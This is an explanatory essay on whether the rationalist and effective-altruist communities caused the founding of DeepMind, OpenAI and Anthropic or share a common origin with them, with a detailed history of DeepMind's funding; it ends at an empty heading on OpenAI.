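# Did the rationalist community cause modern AI development, or do both come from the same culture?

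## What are the rationalists said to have caused, and what is the rival explanation?

The rationalist community is a movement of people, many of them programmers, who try to reason more accurately and think that advanced artificial intelligence could be very dangerous. It formed in the late 2000s around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three companies that train the most capable AI models, have had investors, founders, board members and staff with ties to this movement or to the closely related effective altruism movement. Some writers conclude that the two movements helped bring about modern AI. The rival explanation is that the movements and the companies both grew out of an older technical culture of analytical people who grew up on science fiction and were likely to meet whatever they worked on.

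### The communities and the companies

Yudkowsky's institute is older than the rationalist community. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026), a primer on the movement, he began writing in 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and had started his own site, LessWrong, by 2009. His hundreds of essays from those years, known as the Sequences, cover probability, evolutionary psychology, errors of judgement and the risks of AI. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* repeats the usual account that rationalist writing began in the comments section of Overcoming Bias.

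Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person at nearly everything. The rationalists worry most that somebody will build a superintelligence before anybody knows how to give it aims compatible with human survival. They call the task of giving it such aims "alignment".

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. It took shape around 2009 to 2011, largely at Oxford, and focused much of its early attention on global poverty. Many of its members came to believe that reducing the risk from advanced AI was among the best uses of their money and careers. In their work on AI risk, they share people, conferences and donors with the rationalists. The largest of these donors is Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient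 Giving in 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

DeepMind opened in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in San Francisco in December 2015, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In 2021, a group of OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, left to start Anthropic. Companies that train the most capable models are called frontier labs.

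Effective altruism did not yet have its name when DeepMind opened, and LessWrong was about a year old. In a conversation recorded by the blogger Zack M. Davis in October 2025, Michael Vassar, who ran the Singularity Institute for a time, recalled that he and his friends did not use the term "rationalist community" in 2008. So if anyone from this circle helped create DeepMind, it was a handful of individuals around the institute, because there was no mass movement of readers yet. By 2021 that movement existed, so a claim about Anthropic can involve many more people and much more money.

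### The claim that the communities caused it

Kleske makes one of the strongest versions of the claim, writing that the three labs "trace their intellectual DNA to an internet subculture". Shared ideas don't prove that the subculture influenced the labs, however, since both could have inherited those ideas from the same culture.

A more detailed case appeared in a *New York Times* essay of September 2026, which the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) republished in English on 9 September. Ara's text seems to have been translated out of English and back, so its exact wording deserves little weight. Ara identifies the author only as a computer science professor at Georgetown University. This is probably Cal Newport, who holds such a post. On his blog that month, he links more than once to a *Times* essay of 5 September on the same theme but doesn't say he wrote it, whereas in *It's Time to Investigate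 the AI Labs*, Newport (2026) calls a later *Times* op-ed his own.

The essay begins with Yudkowsky as a teenager among the Extropians, a small group of technological optimists, and follows him to the Sequences and MIRI before turning to the community's ties to the AI labs. Peter Thiel, the first big investor in DeepMind, met two of its founders, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, through Yudkowsky. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman reportedly led a weekly reading group on Yudkowsky's texts, and Altman has publicly credited Yudkowsky with speeding up AGI. Some of the directors who briefly removed Altman in 2023 had rationalist connections. Emmett Shear, their replacement for Altman, was active enough in the community that Yudkowsky had named a character after him in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction that brought the movement many of its readers. The Amodeis left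 OpenAI partly because they thought it was not taking alignment seriously.

From this list, the author concludes only that rationalism's influence "helps explain why these AI leaders speak the way they do", not that it produced the companies. On this view, when Dario Amodei talks of a technology that will test humanity as a species, he is talking as people in rationalist circles have talked for years, and has not necessarily seen alarming new evidence. The author concedes that neither Altman nor Amodei would probably call himself a rationalist today, but holds that their ties to the movement made the radical idea that AI must change everything feel normal to them.

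That claim is about tone and expectations, and it could be true even if the same models would have appeared in the same year without Yudkowsky. The evidence for it also supports it better than it would support the larger claim, because it concerns how people speak about AI. The author asks how things would look if generative AI had come from companies without rationalist connections, and points to China, where leaders treat AI as a lower-risk technology to share and sell, and to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who dismisses the apocalyptic talk as useless. Huang is a weak comparison because he sells chips to the labs and does not run one, which could account for his different tone. He also says that "many of us grew up and enjoyed science fiction", which attributes the talk to a shared upbringing and leaves Yudkowsky out of it. On this point, the essay's best example of someone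 outside rationalism supports the rival explanation.

Newport goes further under his own name. He asks why Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much effort into agents, programs that use a language model to act for long periods without supervision, when most of what customers pay for does not need them. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport (2026) offers what he calls a guess, that a "technological salvation ideology", a phrase he takes from the science journalist Adam Becker, shaped Altman, Amodei and many of their employees, who see such agents as the best route to superintelligence. Later that month Newport asked Congress to find out whether "apocalyptic futurist ideologies" affect which research the labs pursue and how fast. If they do, they influence what the labs build as well as what they say. But Newport's request for an inquiry implies that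 he does not yet have the evidence. Becker also describes the ideology as a Silicon Valley one, so even if Newport is right, the credit or blame may belong to a wider group than the rationalists.

Cade Metz, a *New York Times* technology reporter who has been working on a book about the community, made the broader claim in August 2025. He said that the community "has driven a lot of what is happening here" and that people need to understand that. Davis had asked to question him about his article on the movement, and published the exchange as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, in which Davis appears as ZMD. Lighthaven is the community's conference venue in Berkeley. Davis brought up Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI and whose own estimate of the existential threat is above 50%. Davis said Hinton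 clearly did not get this from Harry Potter fan fiction, and asked how the worry could then be a quasi-religious one that rationalists spread. Metz answered that many of Hinton's students, equally expert, disagree with him, and then made his claim about the community.

It is hard to say how much Metz meant. The two were arguing about the debate over AI risk, and a moment later he called the community a key part of "the debate", so he may have meant that it drives the argument more than the engineering. He did not explain how it does so, and when discussing Hinton he had shifted from where the worry comes from to whether experts share it. Davis's side offers some support for the reading that the community drives the engineering too. In a comment under the interview, someone who appears to be Davis says that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are "causally downstream" of an internet ideology most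 readers have never heard of, and that this makes it a legitimate story. Metz and Davis therefore seem to agree on causation, though they disagree about whether the ideology is a faith.

Some of the people best placed to know have said the same with regret. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka and Pace (2023) explained why they were closing a shared workspace for people working on AI risk. One reason was their belief that the communities had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding all three labs and that AI had probably come sooner as a result, though they were quite uncertain how to feel about it. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted the passage in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, but he congratulated the movements on their influence and called the people who warn of doom the greatest accelerationists in practice. An admission against interest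 is usually some evidence for a claim, but this one is a little weaker than usual because a movement that blames itself for the most important technology of the age is also claiming a large part in history.

### The common-origin explanation

People who doubt the causal claim mostly do not dispute the list of ties. One blogger at try·st·imu·li, after reading the philosopher Émile Torres, who blames people who fear AI for much of the current race to build it, wrote that the involvement Torres describes "seems accurate". But the blogger thinks Torres forgot to imagine a world without those people. The idea of AGI was widespread for decades before them, mostly as a good thing that progress would bring, and Yudkowsky himself was at first enthusiastic about it.

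The strongest version of the rival explanation starts with a culture that was recognisable well before 2000. Its members were technically gifted, programmed young, read science fiction, liked to settle questions by calculation, and assumed that machines would one day think. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, traces the idea of self-improving AI, which the labs now treat as a plan, to a paper of the 1960s. Some people from this culture wrote about the dangers of superintelligence and formed a community around the subject, while others earned doctorates in machine learning and started companies. They read the same books, went to the same conferences, and called the same few investors who took such ideas seriously. They did help one another, for example with introductions, but their world was so small and sociable that someone else would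 soon have given the same help. On this account, the founders did not need Yudkowsky to tell them that AGI was possible or that it would matter more than anything else. They had believed this since childhood, which is why his essays found readers among them.

On this account, the ties between the rationalist community and modern AI development are evidence that both come from the same culture, and finding more ties would not show that one caused the other.

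The explanation has the advantage of covering Hinton, who came to fear AI without belonging to the community, and it accounts for a fear and an ambition that are both much older than LessWrong. In the October conversation, Vassar insisted that the danger of building machines that replace their makers was obvious to the audiences of *Frankenstein* and the first robot stories, and to any child who has seen an imitation of them. But he was explaining the fear. A company needs people who want to build such machines, and a story in which the robot destroys its makers would not obviously attract them.

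The rival explanation also has a weakness, because "an older technical culture" can include nearly anyone in computing. If having read Isaac Asimov is enough to belong, then the culture contains millions of people who never tried to build AGI, and it cannot explain why a few dozen did. Proponents need to specify the beliefs in question, show that the founders held them before they met any rationalists, and show that people with those beliefs and no rationalist friends went on to do similar things. They also need to claim that the community added little or nothing. Every movement has roots in something older, so nobody on the other side would deny the weaker claim that this one does.

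### What "caused modern AI" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. "The rationalists caused modern AI" can be a claim about any of these:

- the techniques, in the sense that without the communities nobody would have found the methods that make today's models work;
- the companies, in the sense that DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic would not exist;
- the timing, in the sense that similar systems would have come along later, or possibly earlier;
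- the character of the companies, meaning their stated missions, their safety teams, the research they choose and the way their leaders talk.

The claim about techniques is the hardest to support. Several groups tend to be looking for useful machine learning methods at once, and the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, came from researchers at Google in 2017. The best argument for the claim concerns two later contributions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate as better, and the scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. The blogger henryaj argues in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that RLHF turned text predictors into something useful, and that a small group of effective altruists worked out the scaling laws early,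 which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. In the same passage, henryaj admits that all of this might have happened anyway. The scaling argument is more about investors' willingness to take risks than about invention, so it bears at least as much on timing as on technique.

Claims about companies are easier to investigate than claims about AI as a whole, because companies have founders, first investors and dates. But the two are easy to confuse. If DeepMind had never opened, Hassabis and Legg would presumably have kept working on AI elsewhere, and so would the people they hired.

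Habryka and Pace had timing in mind, and anyone estimating how much sooner modern AI arrived has to specify what they are comparing it with. Ten years would be an enormous effect, but six months would matter little unless one believes that time was badly needed for something.

The *Times* essay claims that the rationalists shaped the character of AI companies, which is the easiest of the claims to believe. Founders choose a company's mission and its first employees, so what they have read can influence the company even if it had no effect on whether the company would exist. But the rival explanation applies here too. A founder who grew up on stories about thinking machines might say that AI will decide humanity's fate without ever having read LessWrong.

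Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose that none of the three companies would have formed without the communities, but that Google's own researchers and a few firms in other countries would have built equivalent models in the same years. The communities would then have caused the companies and their character, but had almost no effect on the techniques or the date. Conversely, a movement might found no companies and still, by talking loudly about how powerful AGI would be, lead governments and investors to start funding it sooner.

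### Four histories behind the same ties

People with rationalist or effective-altruist connections seem to be unusually common in AI. Josh Marshall, an outsider to the subject who edits the American political news site Talking Points Memo, wrote there in September 2026 that these overlapping groups are "very big in the AI world" (*We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*). If he is right, at least four different histories could explain it.

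In the simplest account, the community is the cause, because people read the Sequences, decide that AGI is the most important thing in the world, and join or fund a lab. Kleske describes the workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques at around $3,900 for four days, as a pipeline into safety research at MIRI and the labs. Marshall mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, and who had spent formative years in London's rationalist circles before moving to the United States. The order of events in Coxon's case fits this account, but order alone doesn't establish cause, since a person who pays to spend four days among people who worry about AI was quite likely interested already.

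The common-origin explanation is that the older culture makes a person more likely to become a rationalist and, separately, more likely to work on AGI. Being a rationalist and working on AGI would then be correlated, although neither causes the other. Statisticians call a factor like this culture a common cause.

The community may also have been a channel for an older culture, which supplied the dream that the community turned into careers, money and introductions. Davis in effect argues for this in an August 2025 email to Metz, where he asks why Yudkowsky had these effects and Ray Kurzweil did not. Kurzweil, an inventor and author, was promising superintelligence to a large public well before LessWrong existed, and his books fit the label of techno-religion far better. Davis answers that visions of immortality and nanotechnology did not persuade on their own, whereas Yudkowsky's philosophy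 of reasoning was credible to people who already spoke the language of science and technology. If the old culture had been enough by itself, Kurzweil should have had the same effects. The argument depends on Kurzweil having had little effect on the people who founded the labs, which Davis assumes and only the founders' own histories can confirm. Vassar thinks that Kurzweil's predictions have held up remarkably well and that Yudkowsky overtook him because warnings of apocalypse win an audience faster than a good record does.

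If the older culture influenced AI development through the rationalist community, both camps are partly right, because the culture was the remote cause and the community the immediate one. Without the community, the culture would have had less effect, unless it had found another way to influence AI.

Finally, the influence may run from the labs to the community. As the labs became rich and famous, people who wanted to work at them, or who were frightened by them, had a reason to get involved with the community that had been discussing AGI all along. A headcount made today mixes these latecomers with the people who were there at the start. For example, Habryka and Pace estimate that 500 to 600 people used the workspace they ran, but it opened in August 2021, when all three labs already existed. It can't have helped to found them, though it may have helped them hire later.

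### A worked example

A small calculation shows how far a common cause can go towards imitating an effect. All the numbers in it are invented.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000,000 technical people, 100,000 grew up in the older culture. Of these, 10% become rationalists and 1% work on AGI. Among the other 900,000, the rates are 0.1% and 0.01%. Within each group, rationalists are as likely to work on AGI as non-rationalists. The expected numbers are as follows.

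| | Rationalists | Of these, work on AGI | Non-rationalists | Of these, work on AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grew up in the older culture | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 90,000 | 900 (1%) |
| Everyone else | 900 | 0.09 (0.01%) | 899,100 | 89.91 (0.01%) |
| All | 10,900 | 100.09 (0.92%) | 989,100 | 989.91 (0.10%) |

In the bottom row, rationalists work on AGI about nine times as often as other technical people (0.92% against 0.10%), even though joining the community has no effect on anyone in this example. The gap arises because about 92% of the rationalists come from the older culture, compared with only about 9% of the non-rationalists. Within each of the other rows, rationalists and non-rationalists work on AGI at the same rate, 1% among people from the older culture and 0.01% among everyone else. Someone who saw only the bottom row could easily conclude, wrongly, that the community sends people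 into the field.

Metz told Davis that after years of covering the field he could "recognize what someone is going to do" from how close they were to the ideology. He may well be right. In the invented population, membership weakly predicts who works on AGI, even though joining the community changed nobody's career. A rationalist there is about nine times as likely as anyone else to work on AGI, though more than 99% of rationalists do not.

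The same comparison can also detect a real effect. If joining doubled a person's chance of working on AGI, the gap in the bottom row would grow to about eighteen times, while the gap in each of the other rows would be exactly two times. The raw figure in the bottom row would still exaggerate the effect, but the comparison within the other rows would give its correct size.

Under the common-cause numbers, 900 of the 90,000 people who grew up in the older culture and never joined the community work on AGI. If the culture instead has its effect only through the community, those 90,000 work on AGI at the same 0.01% rate as everybody else, so only 9 of them do. To tell the two histories apart, a researcher would count how many technically minded science-fiction readers who had no contact with Yudkowsky's circle tried to build AGI. To check whether interest in AGI led people to the community, rather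 than the reverse, the researcher would also need to know which came first.

The older culture is hard to measure. A crude measure, such as whether someone liked science fiction, misses part of the common cause, so a false gap remains between people in the same group who did and didn't meet the rationalists. Sorting people by something the community can change causes the opposite error. If the Sequences convinced some people that superintelligence is near, comparing believers only with other believers hides a real effect. Researchers have to sort people by what they were like before they met any rationalists. The debate has included very little of this work and relies instead on stories about named people.

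### Why a single introduction needs another test

Stories about named people suit a different question. Yudkowsky's introduction of Hassabis and Legg to Thiel happened once, so there is no rate to measure and no group of similar companies, with and without such an introduction, to compare.

The table can't help here, even in principle, because it reports only averages. Even if joining the community made no difference to the average person's chance of working on AGI, one member might still have made a phone call that led to a company's founding. In a population of a million, that call would not change the second decimal place of the average. The three labs had a few dozen founders at most, so a handful of such events could matter more to the history than all the career choices in the table.

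How much a single event contributed to an outcome depends on what would have happened without it. Would Hassabis and Legg have reached Thiel another way? If not, would another investor have funded AGI research in 2010, and if so, how much later and on what conditions? If no money had come at all, would the founders have carried on with a smaller company, or gone to a university or to Google? An introduction that saved three months of searching would be a minor cause of the company's existence, but one that reached the only willing investor in the world would be a major cause.

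Replacements are easy to imagine, so the claim that "someone else would have done it" should meet a strict standard. It is persuasive only if we can name someone who had the money or the skill at the time and was looking for that sort of project. Otherwise it only restates the common-origin explanation.

Judging what the community caused also requires choosing an alternative world to compare with the real one. The blogger at try·st·imu·li mentions two, one in which the people who fear AI never existed and one in which they exist but keep to their own corner of the internet. A third differs from the real world only in that one conversation with Thiel never takes place. The Singularity Institute still holds its conferences in that world, and Thiel may still attend them, so the most likely substitute for the lost introduction is another introduction by the same circle. If removing only the conversation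 changes little, the conversation was replaceable, but the community could still have been essential. Testing that requires removing the institute and its conferences too, and asking whether people from the older culture would have built something like them under another name.

The three foundings are also not independent of one another. OpenAI's founders acted partly out of unease that Google owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came out of OpenAI. If the introduction was decisive for DeepMind in London, it also had some effect on the other two companies, whatever the rationalists did for them directly. If it was replaceable, the causal claim has to rest on what the rationalists did for OpenAI and Anthropic, which were founded in San Francisco five and eleven years later.

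## Would DeepMind have been founded without Yudkowsky and his institute?

Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, tells the best-known version of how DeepMind began in *The Optimist*, a biography of Sam Altman. WIRED published that part as an excerpt in May 2025. Hagey gives Yudkowsky a role at both ends of the story, first as the speaker who got one of the founders interested and later as the man who introduced two of them to their investor. Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, follows the company from the side of Demis Hassabis, who sat for more than thirty hours of interviews. The main steps are these:

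- In 2000, Yudkowsky gave a talk at a company run by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Shane Legg, who worked for Goertzel, dates his serious interest in superintelligence to that talk.
- In 2005, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began to fund the Singularity Institute.
- In 2008, Legg finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence.
- In 2009, Legg met Hassabis at University College London.
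- In August 2010, at the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel, who invested $2.25 million.
- In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind for a reported $650 million.

### How Legg came to AGI

In interviews, Legg traces his views on AGI to Ray Kurzweil rather than to Yudkowsky. In October 2023 Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, asked him how he had arrived, long before the current boom, at an AGI forecast that still looked reasonable. Legg answered that he had formed his views around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took from the book the claims that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that, if this was true, algorithms that improved with more of both would keep gaining in value, so people would look for them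 and probably find them. He calculated that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. He expected this to lead to AGI, and put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%.

Legg told TIME the same story that year. He was a software engineer when he made the forecast, and he took it seriously enough to start a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003.

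Hagey's version and Legg's are compatible. The talk came about a year before the book, and Legg could have got his interest in superintelligence from the talk and his forecast from the book. Patel asked where Legg's date came from, not who first made him think about superintelligence, so Yudkowsky's absence from the answer is only weak evidence that the talk didn't matter. But the decision that led to DeepMind was Legg's return to university, which TIME traces to the forecast.

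Legg also worked as a programmer for Goertzel, who, according to Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, helped organise AGI as a research field through books, workshops and conferences. Legg came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2002, unaware that a physicist had already used it, and he and Goertzel made it popular. Working for Goertzel and reading Kurzweil would probably have led Legg to the subject even if he hadn't heard Yudkowsky speak.

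Kurzweil had a large effect on at least one founder of DeepMind, which counts against Davis's argument that Yudkowsky influenced AI and Kurzweil did not.

Yudkowsky may have contributed more to Legg's fear of AGI than to his wish to build it. Nothing in the argument Legg took from Kurzweil is about danger, but Legg told Patel that he had worried about AGI safety since well before DeepMind. In the 2011 LessWrong interview that TIME cites for the 2028 forecast, he ranked AI as the century's top risk, ahead of an engineered pathogen. The institute's Canadian arm also gave him a $10,000 prize.

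Legg did not accept the institute's strategy, however. In a blog post written before DeepMind existed, he wrote that the institute believed only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could be safe. He thought that relying on a single project would almost certainly fail, and suggested that the institute act as a kind of venture capital firm, backing several promising AGI teams and dropping those that made no progress. He later co-founded DeepMind with money from one of the institute's donors.

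An undated interview that Legg gave after finishing his thesis supports the view that he was close to this circle but not a product of it. In *Interview with Shane Legg*, Despres asked him which Extropian values he preferred, and Legg replied that he didn't know much about Extropians, the group in which Yudkowsky had started out. When asked what he would love to accomplish before he died, Legg said, "Invent a powerful AGI and have it make the world a much better place."

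### The meeting with Hassabis

Legg and Hassabis met because both were doing research at University College London, Legg as a postdoctoral researcher and Hassabis after a doctorate in neuroscience. Yudkowsky had no part in their meeting beyond any influence he had on Legg's choice of career. Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens and did not come from the rationalists' world. Mallaby writes that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd", in a passage quoted in *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the biography. The singularity is the moment, forecast by Kurzweil and others, when machines more intelligent than people begin to change the world faster than people can follow. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend of the Hassabis family.

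The obvious alternative to Legg as Hassabis's scientific partner was David Silver, a friend from Cambridge and an expert in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error. According to *Book Review*, a post on the blog Millicosm that retells Mallaby's story, Silver was still wary after the failure of the video game company he and Hassabis had built together, so Hassabis turned to Legg. Silver joined DeepMind later.

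Legg might not have waited for another chance either. He told Despres that he was interested in applying machine learning to finance and "might well find myself involved with that". He also said he would like to contribute to AI safety but didn't expect much, because the problem was so hard. So the meeting in London may have mattered as much as anything that happened in California. People arguing about who caused modern AI seldom mention it, because no movement can take credit for it.

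Legg did give Hassabis access to people in the rationalists' world. The Millicosm post describes Legg as Hassabis's link to a scene that included Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Marcus Hutter, the theorist who had supervised Legg's doctorate. Hassabis got to the Summit through Legg.

### The Summit and the introduction

Thiel, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky started the Singularity Summit in 2006. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby described the event as full of people who were enthusiastic about AI before it worked, and as "on the borderline between visionary and weirdo". Hassabis went in 2010 because he had heard that California had real venture capitalists. When he was raising money for his games company in London in the late 1990s, one self-described venture capitalist had taken him to lunch, plied him with alcohol and offered him a job as a currency trader.

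According to the Millicosm post, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who then introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel. This matches Hagey's account. In the talk, Mallaby left Yudkowsky out and concentrated on what Hassabis did with the opportunity. Because Thiel, like Hassabis, was a strong chess player, Hassabis talked to him about the balance between the bishop and the knight instead of his company. Thiel was interested enough to invite him to his house the next day, where Hassabis pitched the company.

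According to tianpan.co (2026), a chapter-by-chapter summary of Mallaby's book, Hassabis expected to have about a minute with Thiel, spent months deciding how to use it, and read everything he could find about him. The summary isn't reliable on every detail, since it puts the founding of OpenAI fourteen months after Google bought DeepMind, when the gap was nearly two years. But if it is right about the preparation, Hassabis had chosen his investor before anyone introduced them. He was also at a conference that Thiel had helped to start, with a colleague who knew people there. If Yudkowsky had missed the conference, Hassabis would very likely have reached Thiel through somebody else.

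Someone else could therefore have made the introduction, but the Summit had no ready substitute. It brought the few people who took AGI seriously together with one of the few rich men who did, and Hassabis had no comparable place to go in London.

A conference like it could probably have existed without Yudkowsky, since Kurzweil had a much larger audience and Goertzel was already organising meetings on AGI. It is less certain that Thiel would have come. By 2010 he had been funding the institute for five years. Yudkowsky may have persuaded him in that time that AGI was possible, in which case the institute helped make him willing to invest in DeepMind, as well as providing the occasion for its founders to meet him. But Thiel may equally have funded Yudkowsky because he already liked ideas of this kind. In the same years he funded research on ageing and a plan to build settlements at sea, and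 nobody suggests that Yudkowsky talked him into those. Most likely, Thiel's own tastes made him willing to hear a pitch about AGI, and his years of contact with the institute meant that the idea was not new to him.

### Would anyone else have paid?

Mallaby's strongest evidence for Thiel's importance is how little Thiel paid for his stake in DeepMind. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Thiel got half of the company for about $2 million, which he called derisively small. Hagey puts the figure at $2.25 million, which would value the whole company at $4.5 million. Founders rarely give up so much in a first round if they have another offer, and Mallaby says Hassabis had none. In his words, "there was no plan B", and nobody else was "crazy enough" to invest when the first product was clearly more than a decade away.

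This doesn't quite show that other investors had refused. Mallaby's talk doesn't list anyone who heard the DeepMind pitch in 2010 and turned it down, and the banker who offered the job in currency trading was considering a different company more than ten years earlier. Having no plan B may mean that Hassabis had tried everyone, or that he aimed at Thiel and stopped looking when Thiel said yes. The low price fits either explanation. It is also the sort of detail that improves a founding story, and Hassabis was Mallaby's main source.

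There are good independent reasons, though, to think the alternatives were poor. DeepMind's business plan, which Hassabis eventually gave to Mallaby, extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted superhuman intelligence by about 2030. Mallaby discusses the plan in Metacast's *Sebastian Mallaby* (2026), a podcast interview, where he also says AI was still more or less in its winter, the field's name for a period when funding and interest decline sharply. A typical venture fund has to return its investors' money in about ten years, so a twenty-year plan with no product was a bad fit for almost any fund, however much the partners liked Hassabis.

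AGI was a disreputable goal as well as a distant one. Legg told TIME that many job applicants found it "completely bonkers" when he raised it, and that he did so partly to see how they would react. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another eminent AI researcher, thought Legg's forecast was crazy, although both changed their minds in 2023. Legg also told Patel that DeepMind's first hire for AGI safety, in about 2013, had already published on the subject but agreed to work on it only part-time, because he feared that giving up other research would hurt his career. An investor who backed such a company risked looking foolish, and most investors don't need to take that risk.

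For a few investors, though, the bad reputation was an attraction. *Book review* reports that Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because the bet was so contrarian, and that by late 2012 he would not invest more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, championed the investment when most people considered AI a dead end, according to Shortform's (2026) summary of another Mallaby interview. Thiel encouraged his partners to make such bets. Because Nosek worked for Thiel's firm, his support did not give DeepMind a second source of money.

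DeepMind's later fundraising gives some idea of how a search for money without Thiel would have gone. According to tianpan.co, the company wanted $65 million in its last round before the sale, and Founders Fund was going to lead the round until its partners changed their minds. Solina Chau, who ran an investment firm for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, put in $13.6 million, Founders Fund still contributed $9.2 million, and the round closed at just over $25 million. If DeepMind could raise less than half of what it wanted when it had about fifty researchers, two researchers with a business plan would have struggled in 2010. But they needed only about $2 million, which a single rich enthusiast could provide, and such people existed outside the rationalists' circle. Chau, for example, met Hassabis in 2012, got on with him, and wanted a larger stake than the $2.5 million he first offered.

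Without the institute and its Summits, DeepMind probably would not have been founded in 2010. Hassabis and Legg would still have met in London and wanted to build AGI, since neither needed Yudkowsky for that, but they would have been looking for money in a bad year with no obvious person to ask. Raising a few million dollars would have become much easier after late 2012, when a neural network from Hinton's laboratory beat every earlier method at recognising images and large technology companies started competing for AI researchers. A delay of two or three years could still have prevented the company's founding, because by 2013 Legg might have been at a hedge fund and Hassabis might have been running a group at Google.

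Legg doubts this kind of reasoning. When Patel asked where AI would be without DeepMind, he said that the company had probably accelerated progress, but that the field was much bigger than DeepMind and many of the same things "would have happened before too long anyway". He added that researchers about to publish an idea often find that someone else has had nearly the same one. His remark is about discoveries, which many laboratories were pursuing. It applies less well to founding an AGI company in 2010, since by his own account DeepMind was the first.

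### Tallinn's investment

The institute's influence on Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in DeepMind, is easier to establish. Tallinn was one of the engineers who built Skype. He told Edge, a website that publishes conversations with scientists and technologists, that he sold his shares to eBay in September 2005, so he had his own money and did not need Thiel or anyone else in the circle. But his concern about AI did come from the circle. In May 2011 he discussed the institute with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and they published an edited account of the call (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). In it, Tallinn says the institute's most important contribution by far was to point out the problem of Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for AI that is safe and beneficial to people. He says the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, and that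 the AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of it.

Tallinn gave this account of his own thinking within about a year of DeepMind's founding, before anyone had much reason to argue over who deserved credit for the company. It explains why an investor who feared AGI would want to be close to people building it, especially when one of them shared his fear. Without the institute, Tallinn would probably have learned of the problem later, if at all, and would have had less reason to take an interest in a small London company with no product.

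Tallinn's money was less essential than Thiel's. The size of his stake seems not to be public, but DeepMind raised more than $50 million before Google bought it, by tianpan.co's count, and its other backers included Thiel, Chau and Elon Musk. Tallinn's case shows that the institute could turn a rich engineer into an AI investor, so it affected the history even if DeepMind would have survived without him.

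### Google's purchase

By 2013 several people wanted to buy all of DeepMind. Hassabis was spending half of his time in California looking for money, according to the Millicosm post, and he hated it. Larry Page of Google was keen to buy the company, partly because his father had worked on early AI as an academic. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned him down after a dinner at which Zuckerberg was as enthusiastic about augmented reality and 3D printing as about AI. Hassabis took this as a sign that Zuckerberg did not understand how much more important AI was. Musk also tried to buy the company, and Hassabis objected that Musk had no serious computing power.

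Yudkowsky's introduction had some influence here too. Mallaby says Musk and Hassabis met because Thiel funded them both. Musk then took a small stake in DeepMind and bragged about it to Page, and the Millicosm post credits the bragging with bringing the company to Google's attention. *Book review* more cautiously calls Musk's role "possibly important".

Google would surely have noticed DeepMind without Musk, though perhaps some months later. In December 2013 DeepMind's researchers showed a program that had learned to play several Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen and the score, and by then every large technology company was hiring in the field. The negotiations suggest that Google mainly wanted the researchers. According to tianpan.co, its lead negotiator proposed paying about $10 million for each of the thirty to forty core researchers, but Hassabis and Suleyman rejected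 this as a little under half of what the company was worth. A buyer that priced the company this way could have hired many of the researchers individually. Facebook was also ready to buy DeepMind if Google did not.

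## How much did rationalists and effective altruists matter to the founding of OpenAI?

Less than two years after Google bought DeepMind, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and a small group of researchers announced a nonprofit laboratory to compete with it. Much of their correspondence from that time is now public because Musk later sued Altman, the co-founder Greg Brockman and OpenAI itself, accusing them of turning a charity into a business. The trial of *Musk v. Altman* began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the jury decided on 18 May that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, so the competing accounts of the founding remain unsettled. The founders' early emails are better evidence than the testimony because they predate the dispute.

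### How ideas about AI risk reached the founders

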